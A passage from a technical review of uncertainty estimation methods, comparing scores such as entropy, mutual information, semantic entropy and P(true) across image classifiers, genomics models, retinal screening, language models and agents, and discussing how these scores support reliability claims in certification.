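The clinic doesn't know the true expected losses, so it has to rank images by an estimate from the ensemble, the total uncertainty for its loss. This is one minus the highest averaged probability if the loss counts wrong labels, and entropy if it is log loss. Hofman and colleagues point out that researchers often use the same curve to grade aleatoric and epistemic measures, which are not designed for this task.

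An experiment to test the theory used 20 shallow decision trees trained on Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest type from map data. It ranked 10,000 test cases by total uncertainty under each loss, then scored each ranking with each loss in turn. Lower values are better, and only values in the same row are comparable.

| Loss charged | Ranked by entropy (log loss) | Ranked by Brier total | Ranked by one minus the top probability |
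|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.942 |
| Brier | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.356 |
| Zero-one | 0.234 | 0.217 | 0.204 |

The matching measure is clearly best only in the last row, though Hofman and colleagues take these results as confirmation. In that row, the average error rate falls from 23.4% to 20.4%, a much larger difference than that between the three runs. In the other two rows, the matching measure and another measure perform almost equally well. This doesn't contradict the proof, which guarantees the best order only if the ensemble's probabilities are right.

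Ranking by epistemic uncertainty alone increased error more than using a measure matched to the wrong loss. With zero-one loss, the average error rate was 27.6% for mutual information and 23.4% for entropy, which are the epistemic and total uncertainty for log loss. On a second dataset, of poker hands, error rates were between 15.6% and 17.1% for the three total measures and between 19.3% and 22.8% for the three epistemic ones.

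### How much the choice matters when cases are handed over

Schweighofer and colleagues ran a similar comparison with ensembles of ten networks on four image collections. They averaged the model's accuracy as the share of images it answered varied from half to all. When the answer came from the ensemble's averaged prediction, predictive entropy reached 90.2%, mutual information 90.1% and average pairwise KL divergence 89.8%, against a baseline of 83.0%. The best measure, at 90.3%, was the sum of predictive entropy and the average KL divergence from the averaged prediction to each member's prediction.

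Using any of these scores therefore produced almost all of the gain, and choosing the best one added little. Averages over such a wide range of thresholds can still hide differences at a single threshold. In Toure and Stephens's retinal experiment, when the model answered 80% of the images, the share of dangerous cases it missed differed by six percentage points between predictive entropy and mutual information.

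The gap is larger when the score measures the uncertainty of a different predictor from the one that answers. When the average gave the answers, the entropy of one member's prediction reached only 89.2%. When that member gave the answers, its own entropy reached 87.5%, while a score that also measured its divergence from all the other members reached 88.2%. A clinic that runs only one network to save computing time would have to use the weaker score, because the better one requires running all the others.

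### Detecting unfamiliar images

For detecting out-of-distribution inputs, there is no comparable proof, because the result depends on which unfamiliar images the researcher chooses. Hofman and colleagues compared the epistemic parts for the three losses by AUROC. These are some of their results:

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Method | Mutual information | Sum of the variances | Zero-one epistemic part |
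|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Dropout | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Deep ensemble | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Laplace | 0.845 | 0.836 | 0.808 |
| ImageNet and house numbers | Dropout | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.857 |
| ImageNet and house numbers | Laplace | 0.994 | 0.956 | 0.983 |

Mutual information came first and the zero-one score came last in all nine combinations of method and unfamiliar dataset tested with CIFAR-10. The zero-one score is zero for every image on which the predictions share a top class, so it cannot rank those images against one another.

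The variance score is close behind on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but with dropout on ImageNet's 1,000 classes it is little better than chance. A likely reason is that squaring makes small probabilities count for very little. Suppose two networks each put all their probability on a different class. The mutual information is 0.69 and the sum of the variances is 0.5. If each network instead spreads its probability evenly over 100 classes, with no class in common, the mutual information is still 0.69, but the sum of the variances falls to 0.005. An unfamiliar image may well produce widely spread predictions like these.

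The comparison left out total uncertainty. Schweighofer and colleagues included it and found that it detected unfamiliar images better than the epistemic scores did. Across 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image collections, the total scores had the highest average AUROC, and an epistemic score came first for only one pair. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that these collections may contain little noise. If familiar images are rarely ambiguous, high entropy of any kind is a sign that an image is unfamiliar. Total uncertainty would probably do worse in a retinal clinic, where many cases are borderline.

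Which score detects shifted images best also depends on how severe the shift is. Schweighofer and colleagues added noise, blur and other corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels. Epistemic scores detected the corrupted images better than the other scores did at intermediate levels. At the highest level, they did about as well as the others. A photograph from a new retinal camera is probably closer to a mildly corrupted image than to one from a different collection, so results on the 16 pairs may be a poor guide to which score would detect it.

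Agreement between measures depends on the inputs too. Rank correlations between many of the scores were high on CIFAR-10 test images but mostly very low on photographs from LSUN, a collection of scenes the networks had not been trained on. If two measures agree on the test set, a developer therefore has little reason to expect them to agree on images from a new source.

### Choosing which images to label

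The ranking of the epistemic scores reverses in active learning, where a developer uses them to choose training data. The model starts with a few labelled images, selects the unlabelled ones about which it is most uncertain, retrains once they are labelled, and repeats the process. A good measure lets the model reach a low error rate with few labels.

Hofman and colleagues ran 50 such rounds with dropout on handwritten digits and two medical collections, one of tissue images and one of blood cells. The zero-one score needed the fewest labels on all three, although it had done worst at detecting unfamiliar images in the CIFAR-10 experiments. They explain that a new label is most useful where plausible predictions favour different classes. Mutual information and variance also rise when the predictions agree on the class but differ in confidence, and labelling such an image may not change any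 of the model's answers. They graded the models by how often they chose the wrong class, which fits this explanation, so a developer who wanted better probabilities might get a different result.

Schweighofer and colleagues got less favourable results for epistemic scores in general. On handwritten digits, mutual information was the best epistemic score, but predictive entropy did equally well. Random selection beat every score until the training set reached about 100 images. On small images of clothing, predictive entropy and average entropy beat all the epistemic scores, and random selection did at least as well as the epistemic scores throughout. These results differ from the experiments described earlier in which mutual information beat predictive entropy. Neither study compared the zero-one score with predictive entropy, so it is unclear which of the two a developer should use.

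### Changing the method on the same task

A fixed measure can also give different results when the method changes. In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues applied many methods to one network architecture on ImageNet. For selective prediction, they ranked images by total uncertainty where the method provided it, and an ordinary single network was highly competitive. At detecting photographs of textures, plants and animals unlike those in ImageNet, deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat the single network. A developer who tested only selective prediction would see little reason to train an ensemble. Evidential networks did worse than the single network at selective prediction and were among the worst methods at detection, which supports their critics.

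In *Hesitation is defeat?* (Manzo and Ive, 2025), two methods agree on one measure and differ on another. Manzo and Ive trained BERT, a language model, to decide from a radiologist's written report whether a patient had fluid in the lungs. Their labels came from CheXpert, a program that uses fixed rules to mark each report as positive, negative or uncertain. About a fifth of the reports were marked uncertain, and they randomly assigned each of these to positive or negative for training. They used disagreement between CheXpert and a second labelling program, NegBio, as a stand-in for disagreement between doctors, and measured how closely each uncertainty score followed it.

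Predictive entropy, a measure of total uncertainty, had a correlation of 0.55 with this disagreement using dropout and 0.54 using a deep ensemble. The standard deviation of the predictions, which measures epistemic uncertainty, had a correlation of 0.35 with dropout but only 0.16 with the ensemble.

However, the random labels produced much of this result. The programs originally disagreed on about 3.6% of reports. After Manzo and Ive replaced each program's uncertain labels with random ones, the figure rose to 10.8%, so at least two-thirds of the disagreements came from the random assignment. The uncertain reports also had random labels in training, which would lead the model to give them a probability near 50%. The factor of two disappeared when Manzo and Ive gave all the uncertain reports the same label. The correlations for the standard deviation were 0.15 with dropout and 0.16 with the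 ensemble when they counted these reports as positive, and 0.08 and 0.07 when they counted them as negative.

The programs are also an imperfect substitute for doctors. Some reports described the heart size as borderline and plainly ruled out fluid in the lungs. NegBio marked many of these reports as uncertain, perhaps because of the word "borderline", while the models were confident and correct. A low correlation with the programs' disagreement can therefore mean that the model labeled the reports more accurately than the programs did.

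### Agreement and disagreement in genomics

A comparison on genomic data shows how much agreement between methods can vary between tasks. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler, 2026) compared dropout, variational inference and deep ensembles of ten networks. Some models predicted which proteins bind to a stretch of DNA or RNA, and others predicted a cell's type from the activity of its genes. The uncertainty score was the standard deviation of a class's predicted probability. Saran and colleagues trained the models to similar accuracy so that differences in the scores would not simply reflect differences in accuracy.

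The experiments compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of input pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the DNA and RNA tasks with one protein per sequence, the median tau between two methods ranged from 0.51 to 0.78. Ignoring ties, this means two methods put about 76% to 89% of pairs in the same order.

Saran and colleagues also listed, for each class, the 100 sequences with the highest uncertainty under each method. On clean simulated DNA, any two lists shared 71 to 80 sequences. On real RNA data, they shared 69 to 88 on average. The test sets were small, so some overlap is expected by chance. The balanced test set with one protein per RNA sequence had 574 sequences in three classes. If each list came from only one class, two random lists of 100 from the same class would share about 52.

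On the simulated DNA, Saran and colleagues then swapped the labels of half the training sequences in two classes. All three methods gave higher uncertainty for those classes, but their lists for the two classes now shared only 42 to 58 sequences. Mutual information also rose for these classes, even though wrong labels are a form of randomness in the data. A high epistemic score can therefore indicate bad labels as well as missing data.

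The methods disagreed far more about cell types. On balanced data, the median tau was 0.12 between dropout and variational inference and −0.12 between dropout and the ensemble, so dropout's order was almost unrelated to the others. All three methods classified about 99% of the cells correctly, but their most uncertain cells contained very different numbers of errors:

| Method | Share of all cells misclassified | Share misclassified in the most uncertain tenth |
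|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | 1.2% | 11% |
| Dropout | 1% | 6% |
| Deep ensemble | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Checking the tenth of cells that each model ranked as most uncertain would find roughly 90% of the variational network's errors, 60% of the dropout network's and 5% of the ensemble's. For the ensemble, checking a random tenth would find more. Almost all of the cells that the ensemble ranked as most uncertain were of one type, and it classified nearly all of them correctly. Despite their good reputation, deep ensembles may therefore not rank uncertainty usefully on a new task.

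### When the choice of formula hardly matters

In the same genomics study, replacing the standard deviation with mutual information changed little. Tau between the two rankings was between 0.85 and 0.98 for every combination of method and task, so they ordered at least 92% of pairs the same way. The rankings from five members of an ensemble and from all ten were about as close, with a tau of 0.90. Both scores also led Saran and colleagues to the same conclusions about how uncertainty changed when they altered the training data.

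This agreement makes sense because mutual information and standard deviation both measure how much the predictions differ from one another. Predictive entropy does not, and its agreement with the standard deviation varied more. On the DNA and RNA tasks, tau was between 0.84 and 0.95. On the cells, it was 0.92 with variational inference, 0.69 with the ensemble and 0.40 with dropout. A developer using one of these models could reasonably choose mutual information or standard deviation, whichever is easier to compute, but should not assume that entropy would give the same order.

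A threshold also has to be set again when a method's settings change. Saran and colleagues ran the same trained networks on simulated DNA, with dropout active in different layers. Accuracy was about 95% each time. The median standard deviation was 0.00002 with dropout in the last layer only and 0.0035 with dropout in all layers. Doubling the dropout rate in all layers raised the median to 0.16. A threshold of 0.1 would flag fewer than half of the sequences in the first two cases and more than half in the third.

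### Scores that ignore which mistake is dangerous

Agreement between standard measures is little comfort if they all leave out the same thing. Suppose two networks grade two retinal photographs, using the four-grade scale of Toure and Stephens, in which grades 2 and 3 are dangerous:

| | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0.2, 0) |
| Network B | (0.2, 0.8, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0, 0.8, 0) |
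| Mutual information | 0.19 | 0.19 |

For the first photograph, the networks disagree about whether the eye is healthy or mildly diseased, and neither condition needs treatment. For the second, one network predicts a healthy eye and the other a dangerous disease. Mutual information, entropy, variance and the top averaged probability are the same for both photographs. Toure and Stephens found the same problem in real predictions, as described earlier.

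Their remedy is to keep the terms of the weighted sum described earlier separate, with one for each grade:

$$C_k=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_k]}{2\,\bar p_k}.$$

In the example, $C_k$ is 0.09 for each of the two grades the networks disagree about, so the sum over the dangerous grades is 0 for the first photograph and 0.09 for the second. Mutual information can also be split exactly by grade, where the term for grade $k$ is the average of $p_k\log(p_k/\bar p_k)$. Toure and Stephens prefer the approximation because it shows directly how the score depends on the variance, and the exact term can shrink for rare grades.

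They also propose a score for confusion between the safe grades $\mathcal S$ and the dangerous grades $\mathcal D$:

$$\sum_{i\in\mathcal S}\sum_{j\in\mathcal D}\sqrt{C_iC_j}\;\max(0,-\rho_{ij}),$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the probabilities of grades $i$ and $j$ across the predictions. A pair of grades adds to the score only if one probability tends to rise when the other falls. The score is 0 for the first photograph and 0.09 for the second, where the correlation is −1.

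The table shows their clinical results with variational inference. Each value is the fraction of dangerous cases among the images that the model answered and called safe, so lower is better.

| Score used to hand images over | Model answers 80% | Average over all shares answered |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the top probability | 0.439 | 0.639 |
| Entropy | 0.401 | 0.604 |
| Mutual information | 0.339 | 0.436 |
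| Variance, all grades | 0.341 | 0.457 |
| Variance, dangerous grades only | 0.409 | 0.650 |
| Sum of $C_k$, dangerous grades only | 0.321 | 0.327 |
| Largest $C_k$ among dangerous grades | 0.302 | 0.285 |
| Confusion between safe and dangerous grades | 0.335 | 0.416 |

Variance and mutual information are nearly tied when they cover all the grades, as in the genomics study. When the score covers only the dangerous grades, variance does worse because it gives rare grades too little weight, and $C_k$ does better than mutual information.

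Of the dangerous cases that the model answered, it still labeled 30% as safe, even with the best score. That is a sensitivity of 70%, below the 85% that the NHS requires for screening, so the better measure doesn't make this model fit for use. The metric also doesn't count needless referrals, so a clinic would have to check those separately.

The best score also depends on the method. The confusion score came first with dropout and with a deep ensemble of five networks, where it averaged 0.223, compared with 0.390 for the largest $C_k$. Toure and Stephens attribute the dropout result to the approximation behind $C_k$, which becomes unreliable when a grade's probabilities are small and unevenly spread. Even with variational inference, only 63% of the images of the most severe grade passed their check for this problem. With the ensemble, more than 85% of those images passed, so the explanation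 does not fit the ensemble result.

The ten scores they compared do not include an obvious rival, the averaged probability of the dangerous grades. When the model answers "safe", this probability is the expected number of missed dangerous cases. The proof by Hofman and colleagues supports this kind of score if the clinic assigns a fixed penalty to each miss. The proof does not apply exactly to the fraction of dangerous cases missed, because the number of dangerous cases among the answered images depends on how the images are ranked. This score needs no ensemble, and without a comparison it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from measuring disagreement and how much from looking only at the dangerous grades.

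Using only the term for the dangerous class can also worsen performance on other tasks, such as detecting unfamiliar patients. In Toure and Stephens's test with intensive-care patients and newborns, the sum of $C_k$ over death and survival had an AUROC of 0.815, slightly above mutual information's 0.802. The term for death alone reached only 0.740, because the newborns' records mainly raised the term for survival. A hospital that wants to catch dangerous mistakes and detect unfamiliar patients may therefore need two scores, each with its own threshold.

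## Uncertainty estimates for language models

The models in these experiments choose from a fixed list of classes. A language model instead writes free text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose a nurse asks a model which drug reverses an opioid overdose. The right answer is naloxone, and a plausible wrong answer is flumazenil, which reverses the effects of benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives.

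### Why free text breaks the earlier measures

Different texts can mean the same thing. Suppose the model writes "Naloxone" with probability 0.4, "Narcan" (a brand name for the same drug) with 0.3, "Give naloxone" with 0.2 and "Flumazenil" with 0.1. The entropy over these four texts is 1.28, the same as if they named four different drugs. Yet the model names the right drug 90% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with "Paris" and "It's Paris".

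An answer's probability also falls as it gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a 20-token answer 0.12. Averaging the log probabilities over the tokens removes this difference but can hide a single improbable token. A 20-token sentence with 19 tokens at 0.99 and a drug name at 0.3 has about the same average as one with every token at 0.93. Length can also distort an evaluation, because if longer answers are more often wrong, a score that only tracks length will seem to detect errors.

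Mutual information also fails, because it needs several models and a deployed language model is usually a single set of weights. With one model, the formula gives zero and counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even where the model lacks a fact. Running the same model ten times does not help, because all ten answers come from the same weights. As Lin and colleagues point out, an assistant therefore can't tell from a single score whether to ask the nurse what she means or look up the drug.

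### Five kinds of score for the overdose question

**Token scores** use the model's probabilities for the token at each position in an answer. One score is the negative log probability of the token the model wrote, and another is the entropy over the whole vocabulary. Taking the average or maximum across positions gives a score for the whole answer. For the overdose question, the position where the drug's name begins matters most. Computing these scores requires access to the token probabilities, which many commercial providers do not supply.

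**Semantic entropy** measures uncertainty over meanings. The software samples several answers, often ten, and a second model checks each pair. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The score is

$$-\sum_k p(C_k)\log p(C_k),$$

where $p(C_k)$ is the share of probability, or simply of samples, in group $k$. In the example, the naloxone group has 0.9 and the flumazenil group 0.1, so the score is 0.33 instead of 1.28.

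Kernel language entropy, a variant of semantic entropy, allows partial matches between answers. Semantic entropy puts "Give naloxone by injection" and "Give naloxone" in separate groups because the first implies the second, but not the reverse. Kernel language entropy links the answers in a graph, counts how many directions of implication hold for each pair, and calculates an entropy from the graph.

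**Consistency scores** measure how far the samples support one another. A score called Deg averages the disagreement over all pairs. Another, EigV, estimates the number of distinct meanings by adding up $\max(0,1-\lambda)$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of a matrix that describes the graph. If every pair either fully agrees or fully disagrees, ten samples give these scores:

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Deg | EigV |
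|---|---|---|---|
| 9 naloxone, 1 flumazenil | 0.33 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 5 naloxone, 5 flumazenil | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 10 naloxone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 flumazenil | 0 | 0 | 1 |

**Stated confidence** is the number or phrase the model writes when the prompt asks how sure it is, such as "Naloxone, 95%".

**P(true)** is calculated by giving the model a second prompt that contains its own answer and asks whether that answer is true or false. The score is the probability of the reply "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". If "true" has a probability of 0.60 and "false" 0.15, the score is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80.

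The last two kinds of score apply to a particular answer, whereas semantic entropy applies to the question, so in the first row of the table it is 0.33 whether the nurse received one of the nine right answers or the wrong one. For models that reason before answering, *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) similarly distinguishes uncertainty about a question from uncertainty given one chain of reasoning.

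### When the model uses words instead of numbers

People and language models use words such as "likely" for different probabilities. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the probabilities that people assign to 115 such phrases. They then had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 use such phrases in their answers, and converted each phrase into a number using the probabilities people had assigned. The resulting scores detected errors better than chance for seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where the scores did worse than chance.

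One cause is that models often say "possible" when they are much more certain than a person using that word would be. Duan and colleagues address this by giving each phrase its own number, based on how often the model's answers containing it are right. This improves an automatic filter, but a nurse who reads "possible" will still take it in the ordinary sense.

Newer models have solved part of this problem. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how models put risks into words. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for conveying how likely an event is, but no model scored above 0.40 for conveying uncertainty.

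### Scores that need only the text

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods that work without token probabilities. They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on 500 questions from each of four datasets, with five samples where a method needed them. On the three datasets with open-ended questions, another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether the answers were right. These are averages over those three datasets and the four models:

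| Method | AUROC for errors | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one run | 0.722 | 0.235 |
| Confidence spread over several candidates, one run | 0.771 | 0.141 |
| The same, five runs | 0.825 | 0.086 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.156 |
| Deg | 0.782 | 0.135 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.781 | 0.133 |
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.162 |

In the second and third rows, the model is prompted for several candidate answers plus "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1. This change alone improved on plain stated confidence, perhaps because the model has to consider alternatives.

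SteerConf repeats a question with prompts that range from very cautious to very confident. It multiplies the average stated confidence by two factors: one that shrinks as the stated confidences vary more, and the share of runs that gave the most common answer. Suppose three prompts produce confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. The average is 0.82, and the first factor lowers it to 0.69. If one of the three answers named a different drug, the second factor would lower the result to 0.46.

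SteerConf has the best AUROC, but it leads the five-run candidate method by only 0.001, and its calibration error is almost twice as high. For GPT-5-mini on questions about a conversation, SteerConf's ECE was 0.44 even though 96% of the answers were right. Wang and Zhang suspect that this model responds too strongly to the most cautious prompt. The calibration figures for the sampling scores need careful interpretation because Wang and Zhang had to convert many of these scores into probabilities first.

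The averages also hide that the better method depends on the model. For the two Qwen models and DeepSeek-V3.2, semantic entropy had a slightly better average AUROC than the one-run candidate method, which needs far less computation. For GPT-5-mini, semantic entropy reached only 0.72, compared with 0.82 for the candidate method. GPT-5-mini got only about 5% of the questions in one dataset wrong, so part of this gap is based on a few dozen errors.

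Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 methods and ranked Deg and EigV first. Their overall ranking for answers without written reasoning covers only Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, which may be too small to assess their own answers well. Results also varied by task. For the smallest Qwen model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.70 on trivia questions but 0.46, below chance, on school mathematics. However, the model got almost every mathematics problem wrong, so the 0.46 depends on very few right answers.

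### Answer length and model size

Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, tested models that answer questions about images. They used 12 open models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL series, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on five collections of general questions. The table gives the AUROC for errors by length of answer:

| Score | Cost in model runs | Short | One sentence | Long |
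|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Highest token entropy | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Stated confidence did poorly because it hardly varied. Of the confidence values the software could read, 80.7% were at the maximum, whether the answer was right or wrong. Almost a tenth of the responses had no readable confidence value. Both problems persisted in larger models.

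Kernel language entropy had the best average AUROC on 11 of the 12 models, although it tied with P(true) on three of those 11. On short answers, token entropy nearly matched it with less than a fifth of the computation, but this required a second run at a higher sampling temperature. Sampling temperature divides the raw scores, as in temperature scaling. The models wrote their answers at a temperature of 0.1, where one token usually has almost all the probability, and token entropy measured at that temperature had an AUROC of only 0.62.

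The advantage of sampling over P(true) shrinks as models grow. P(true)'s average score rose from 0.66 for the smallest models to 0.75 for the largest, while kernel language entropy, which relies on sampling, stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. On long answers from the largest models, P(true) scored higher than kernel language entropy, at 0.76 compared with 0.72.

None of these scores would make the models safe to use alone. On short answers, the models were right 62% of the time. If up to 20% of the answers given may be wrong, a perfect ranking would let the models answer 78 of every 100 questions, 62 correctly and about 16 incorrectly. With kernel language entropy, they could answer 51. On long answers, they could answer 36 with the best score and 70 with a perfect ranking. An error rate of 20% is already far too high for a hospital, and these figures use the best threshold for the test questions,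 which nobody knows in advance.

### Choosing when a safety filter should abstain

Some companies use language models to filter unsafe images and requests. The filter uses the probability that the first token of the model's answer is "unsafe". In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) put the same question to seven open models in 15 wordings. For a given input, the probability of "unsafe" had an average standard deviation of between 0.16 and 0.30 across the wordings, depending on the model and dataset. A filter could therefore block or pass the same image depending on how a developer phrased the prompt.

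Weng and colleagues then compared three scores for deciding when to abstain, using the average over the 15 wordings as the prediction for all three. They tested seven models on two datasets, for 14 comparisons. When the models answered at least half of the inputs, the entropy of the average left the fewest errors in 11 comparisons. When they answered at least 90%, the margin from a single wording left the lowest calibration error in 10 comparisons but never the fewest errors. Entropy left the fewest errors in nine comparisons in that range, and the lowest calibration error in none.

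Entropy's success at identifying errors fits the proof by Hofman and colleagues, because with two classes entropy ranks inputs in the same order as one minus the top averaged probability. The standard deviation across wordings identified inputs on which the models made more mistakes, but it performed best in only two of the 14 comparisons on errors over the wider range.

Even a score that works well needs a new threshold for new data. Weng and colleagues set thresholds on one dataset so that the filter would wrongly flag 5% of safe inputs, but on the other dataset the same thresholds wrongly flagged between 16% and 17% of safe inputs on average.

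### Which results apply to the strongest models

All these studies predate the strongest models available in December 2026. Seifi et al. and Weng et al. used only open models, and GPT-5-mini is a small version of an older commercial model. The methods may therefore rank differently on current systems, particularly since P(true) improved with model size and sampling did not.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested larger commercial models and graded their confidence by Brier score, where lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and GPT-5 scored between 0.117 and 0.141 depending on the amount of reasoning. Within each generation of every model family, the larger model scored better. Newer models did not always improve on older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the previous generation and worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would score. The Brier score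 reflects accuracy as well as calibration, so a larger model's better score does not prove that its confidence is better calibrated.

The 80.7% figure describes open models of up to 72 billion parameters, and the best commercial models may not output full confidence as often. The last two rows of the table of ten samples, however, apply to any model. If a model always gives the same answer, semantic entropy is zero, whether or not the answer is right.

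### Does consistency say anything about correctness?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) build a general criticism on this fact in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*. Clustering algorithms sort data into groups without knowing the right labels. Semantic entropy groups answers explicitly, and EigV does so through the graph. Both can show that the answers form one tight group, but not whether they are correct, so a model that repeats a falsehood it has learned will be rated as certain.

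Chen and colleagues extend the argument to P(true), which they say sorts answers into regions of high and low belief inside the model. Their evidence is a plot of one model's internal states, in which answers with high and low P(true) separate. This is weak evidence because the model calculates P(true) from those states, so some separation is expected. When a model gives the same answer in all ten samples, semantic entropy is always zero, but P(true) can still be low.

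When Qwen2.5-32B answered science questions, semantic entropy, P(true) and EigV often disagreed about which questions were most uncertain. For the top tenth by semantic entropy and the top tenth by P(true), the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on either was 0.080. If each list had 100 questions, they would share about 15, compared with 10 by chance. EigV would share about 37 with P(true) but only about 24 with semantic entropy, although EigV and semantic entropy both compare sampled answers. The low overlap is a good reason not to swap one score for another, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that all three do essentially the same thing.

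Chen and colleagues answer five objections:

- *Settings such as the sampling temperature let engineers adjust a score to their needs.* They reply that choosing a threshold is legitimate, but a score that swings with the temperature does not measure what the model knows.
- *Uncertainty should describe the model's belief, and a false belief is a fault in the model.* They accept the distinction but reply that a safety measure must separate right answers from wrong ones, and that researchers already grade scores this way.
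- *Consistency predicts correctness well enough.* They reply that a high AUROC comes mostly from easy cases and can hide the confident errors that matter most.
- *Free text often has no single right answer.* They reply that a treatment plan can vary in tone, but the dose in it is either safe or toxic.
- *Larger models will solve the problem.* They reply that training on human preferences rewards an authoritative tone, so larger models may become more persuasive when they are wrong.

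The third reply is the strongest. Wang and Zhang's results show that consistency is informative, since Deg ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 78% of the time. But Seifi and colleagues attribute the shortfall in their models to confidently wrong answers that no score ranked as uncertain. The fifth reply is harder to reconcile with their finding that P(true) improves with model size, although P(true) can rank answers better on average while the model still makes some very persuasive errors.

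Chen and colleagues want researchers to report how many errors a score catches while flagging fewer than one in 1,000 right answers. This test is stricter than necessary for a clinic whose doctors can review a tenth of all cases. They also recommend checking individual claims against outside sources, training on labelled right and wrong answers, and comparing scores by the size of the conformal sets they produce. However, if all ten samples name flumazenil, a conformal set built from those samples cannot contain naloxone.

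Comparing a model's answer with one from a different model can expose some errors that the first model makes repeatedly. Wang and Zhang cite earlier work in which even a weaker second model added useful information. Two models trained on similar data may still make the same mistake.

### Agents that act in many steps

A language model can also work as an agent, which carries out a task in steps and uses tools such as search engines. A medical agent might read a patient's records, look up interactions between drugs and draft a prescription. If it misreads a drug's name in the first step, the prescription can be wrong even if every later step is sound and has high confidence. The tools also add uncertainty, since a database may be out of date.

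Multiplying calibrated estimates for each step may not give a calibrated estimate for the whole task. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step task in which each step succeeds half the time. An agent that reports 50% for each step is calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But the task succeeds 50% of the time if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, and never if one step needs heads and the other needs tails. The product is correct if the steps are independent, but an agent's steps rarely are, because each builds on the last. The example also assumes that the agent cannot repair a failed step, although many agents can.

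Lin and colleagues tested four models on real tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Measuring calibration over all steps together also hid overconfidence late in the runs. Lin and colleagues therefore propose calculating calibration error separately at fixed points in each run. Reliable estimates for late points require many runs, because only runs that last that long can be included.

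## Arguing from uncertainty estimates to a claim that a system is reliable

A good test result for an uncertainty score does not by itself show that a system is reliable. A manufacturer who tells a hospital that fewer than 2% of a model's answers will be wrong is arguing from past test cases to future patients. The usual argument has five premises:

1. The measure ranks cases by the risk of a harmful error.
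2. It still does so when the system is in use.
3. The developer set the threshold on data separate from the final test.
4. The person or backup system that takes over handles the remaining cases safely.
5. The developer chose the measure and the metric before seeing the results.

If all five are true and the test was large enough, the error rate among the model's test answers is good evidence of its error rate in use.

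Arguing from uncertainty estimates to reliability is fairly new to certification. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning, safety assessments of conventional systems treat only hardware as failing at random. Assessors do not quantify software reliability and rely on a strict development process instead. The reason, according to Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020) in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, is that an ordinary software fault is reproducible, so the developer should fix it rather than estimate how often it will occur. A neural network is software too, but nobody can foresee how it will react to a slightly shifted image, so Aravantinos and Schlicht treat its errors more like random hardware failures.

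### A claim that holds under one measure only

Suppose a model grades 10,000 test photographs and gets 500 of them wrong, and doctors have time to review 2,000. The developer can choose those 2,000 with either of two measures:

| | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 2,000 photographs handed over | 400 | 300 |
| Errors among the 8,000 answers | 100 | 200 |
| Error rate among the answers | 1.25% | 2.5% |
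| Wrong answers as a share of all photographs | 1% | 2% |
| Right answers as a share of all photographs | 79% | 78% |
| Share of errors detected | 80% | 60% |

The claim that fewer than 2% of the answers are wrong is true with measure A and false with measure B, although the model, its mistakes and the doctors' workload are the same in both columns. If the developer picked the 2,000 photographs at random, 5% of the answers would be wrong.

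The last three rows use metrics from the safety literature. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) defines the remaining error rate as the share of all predictions that are confident and wrong, and the remaining accuracy rate as the share that are confident and right. The remaining error rate equals the generalised risk described earlier. The share of errors detected corresponds to "diagnostic coverage" in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles.

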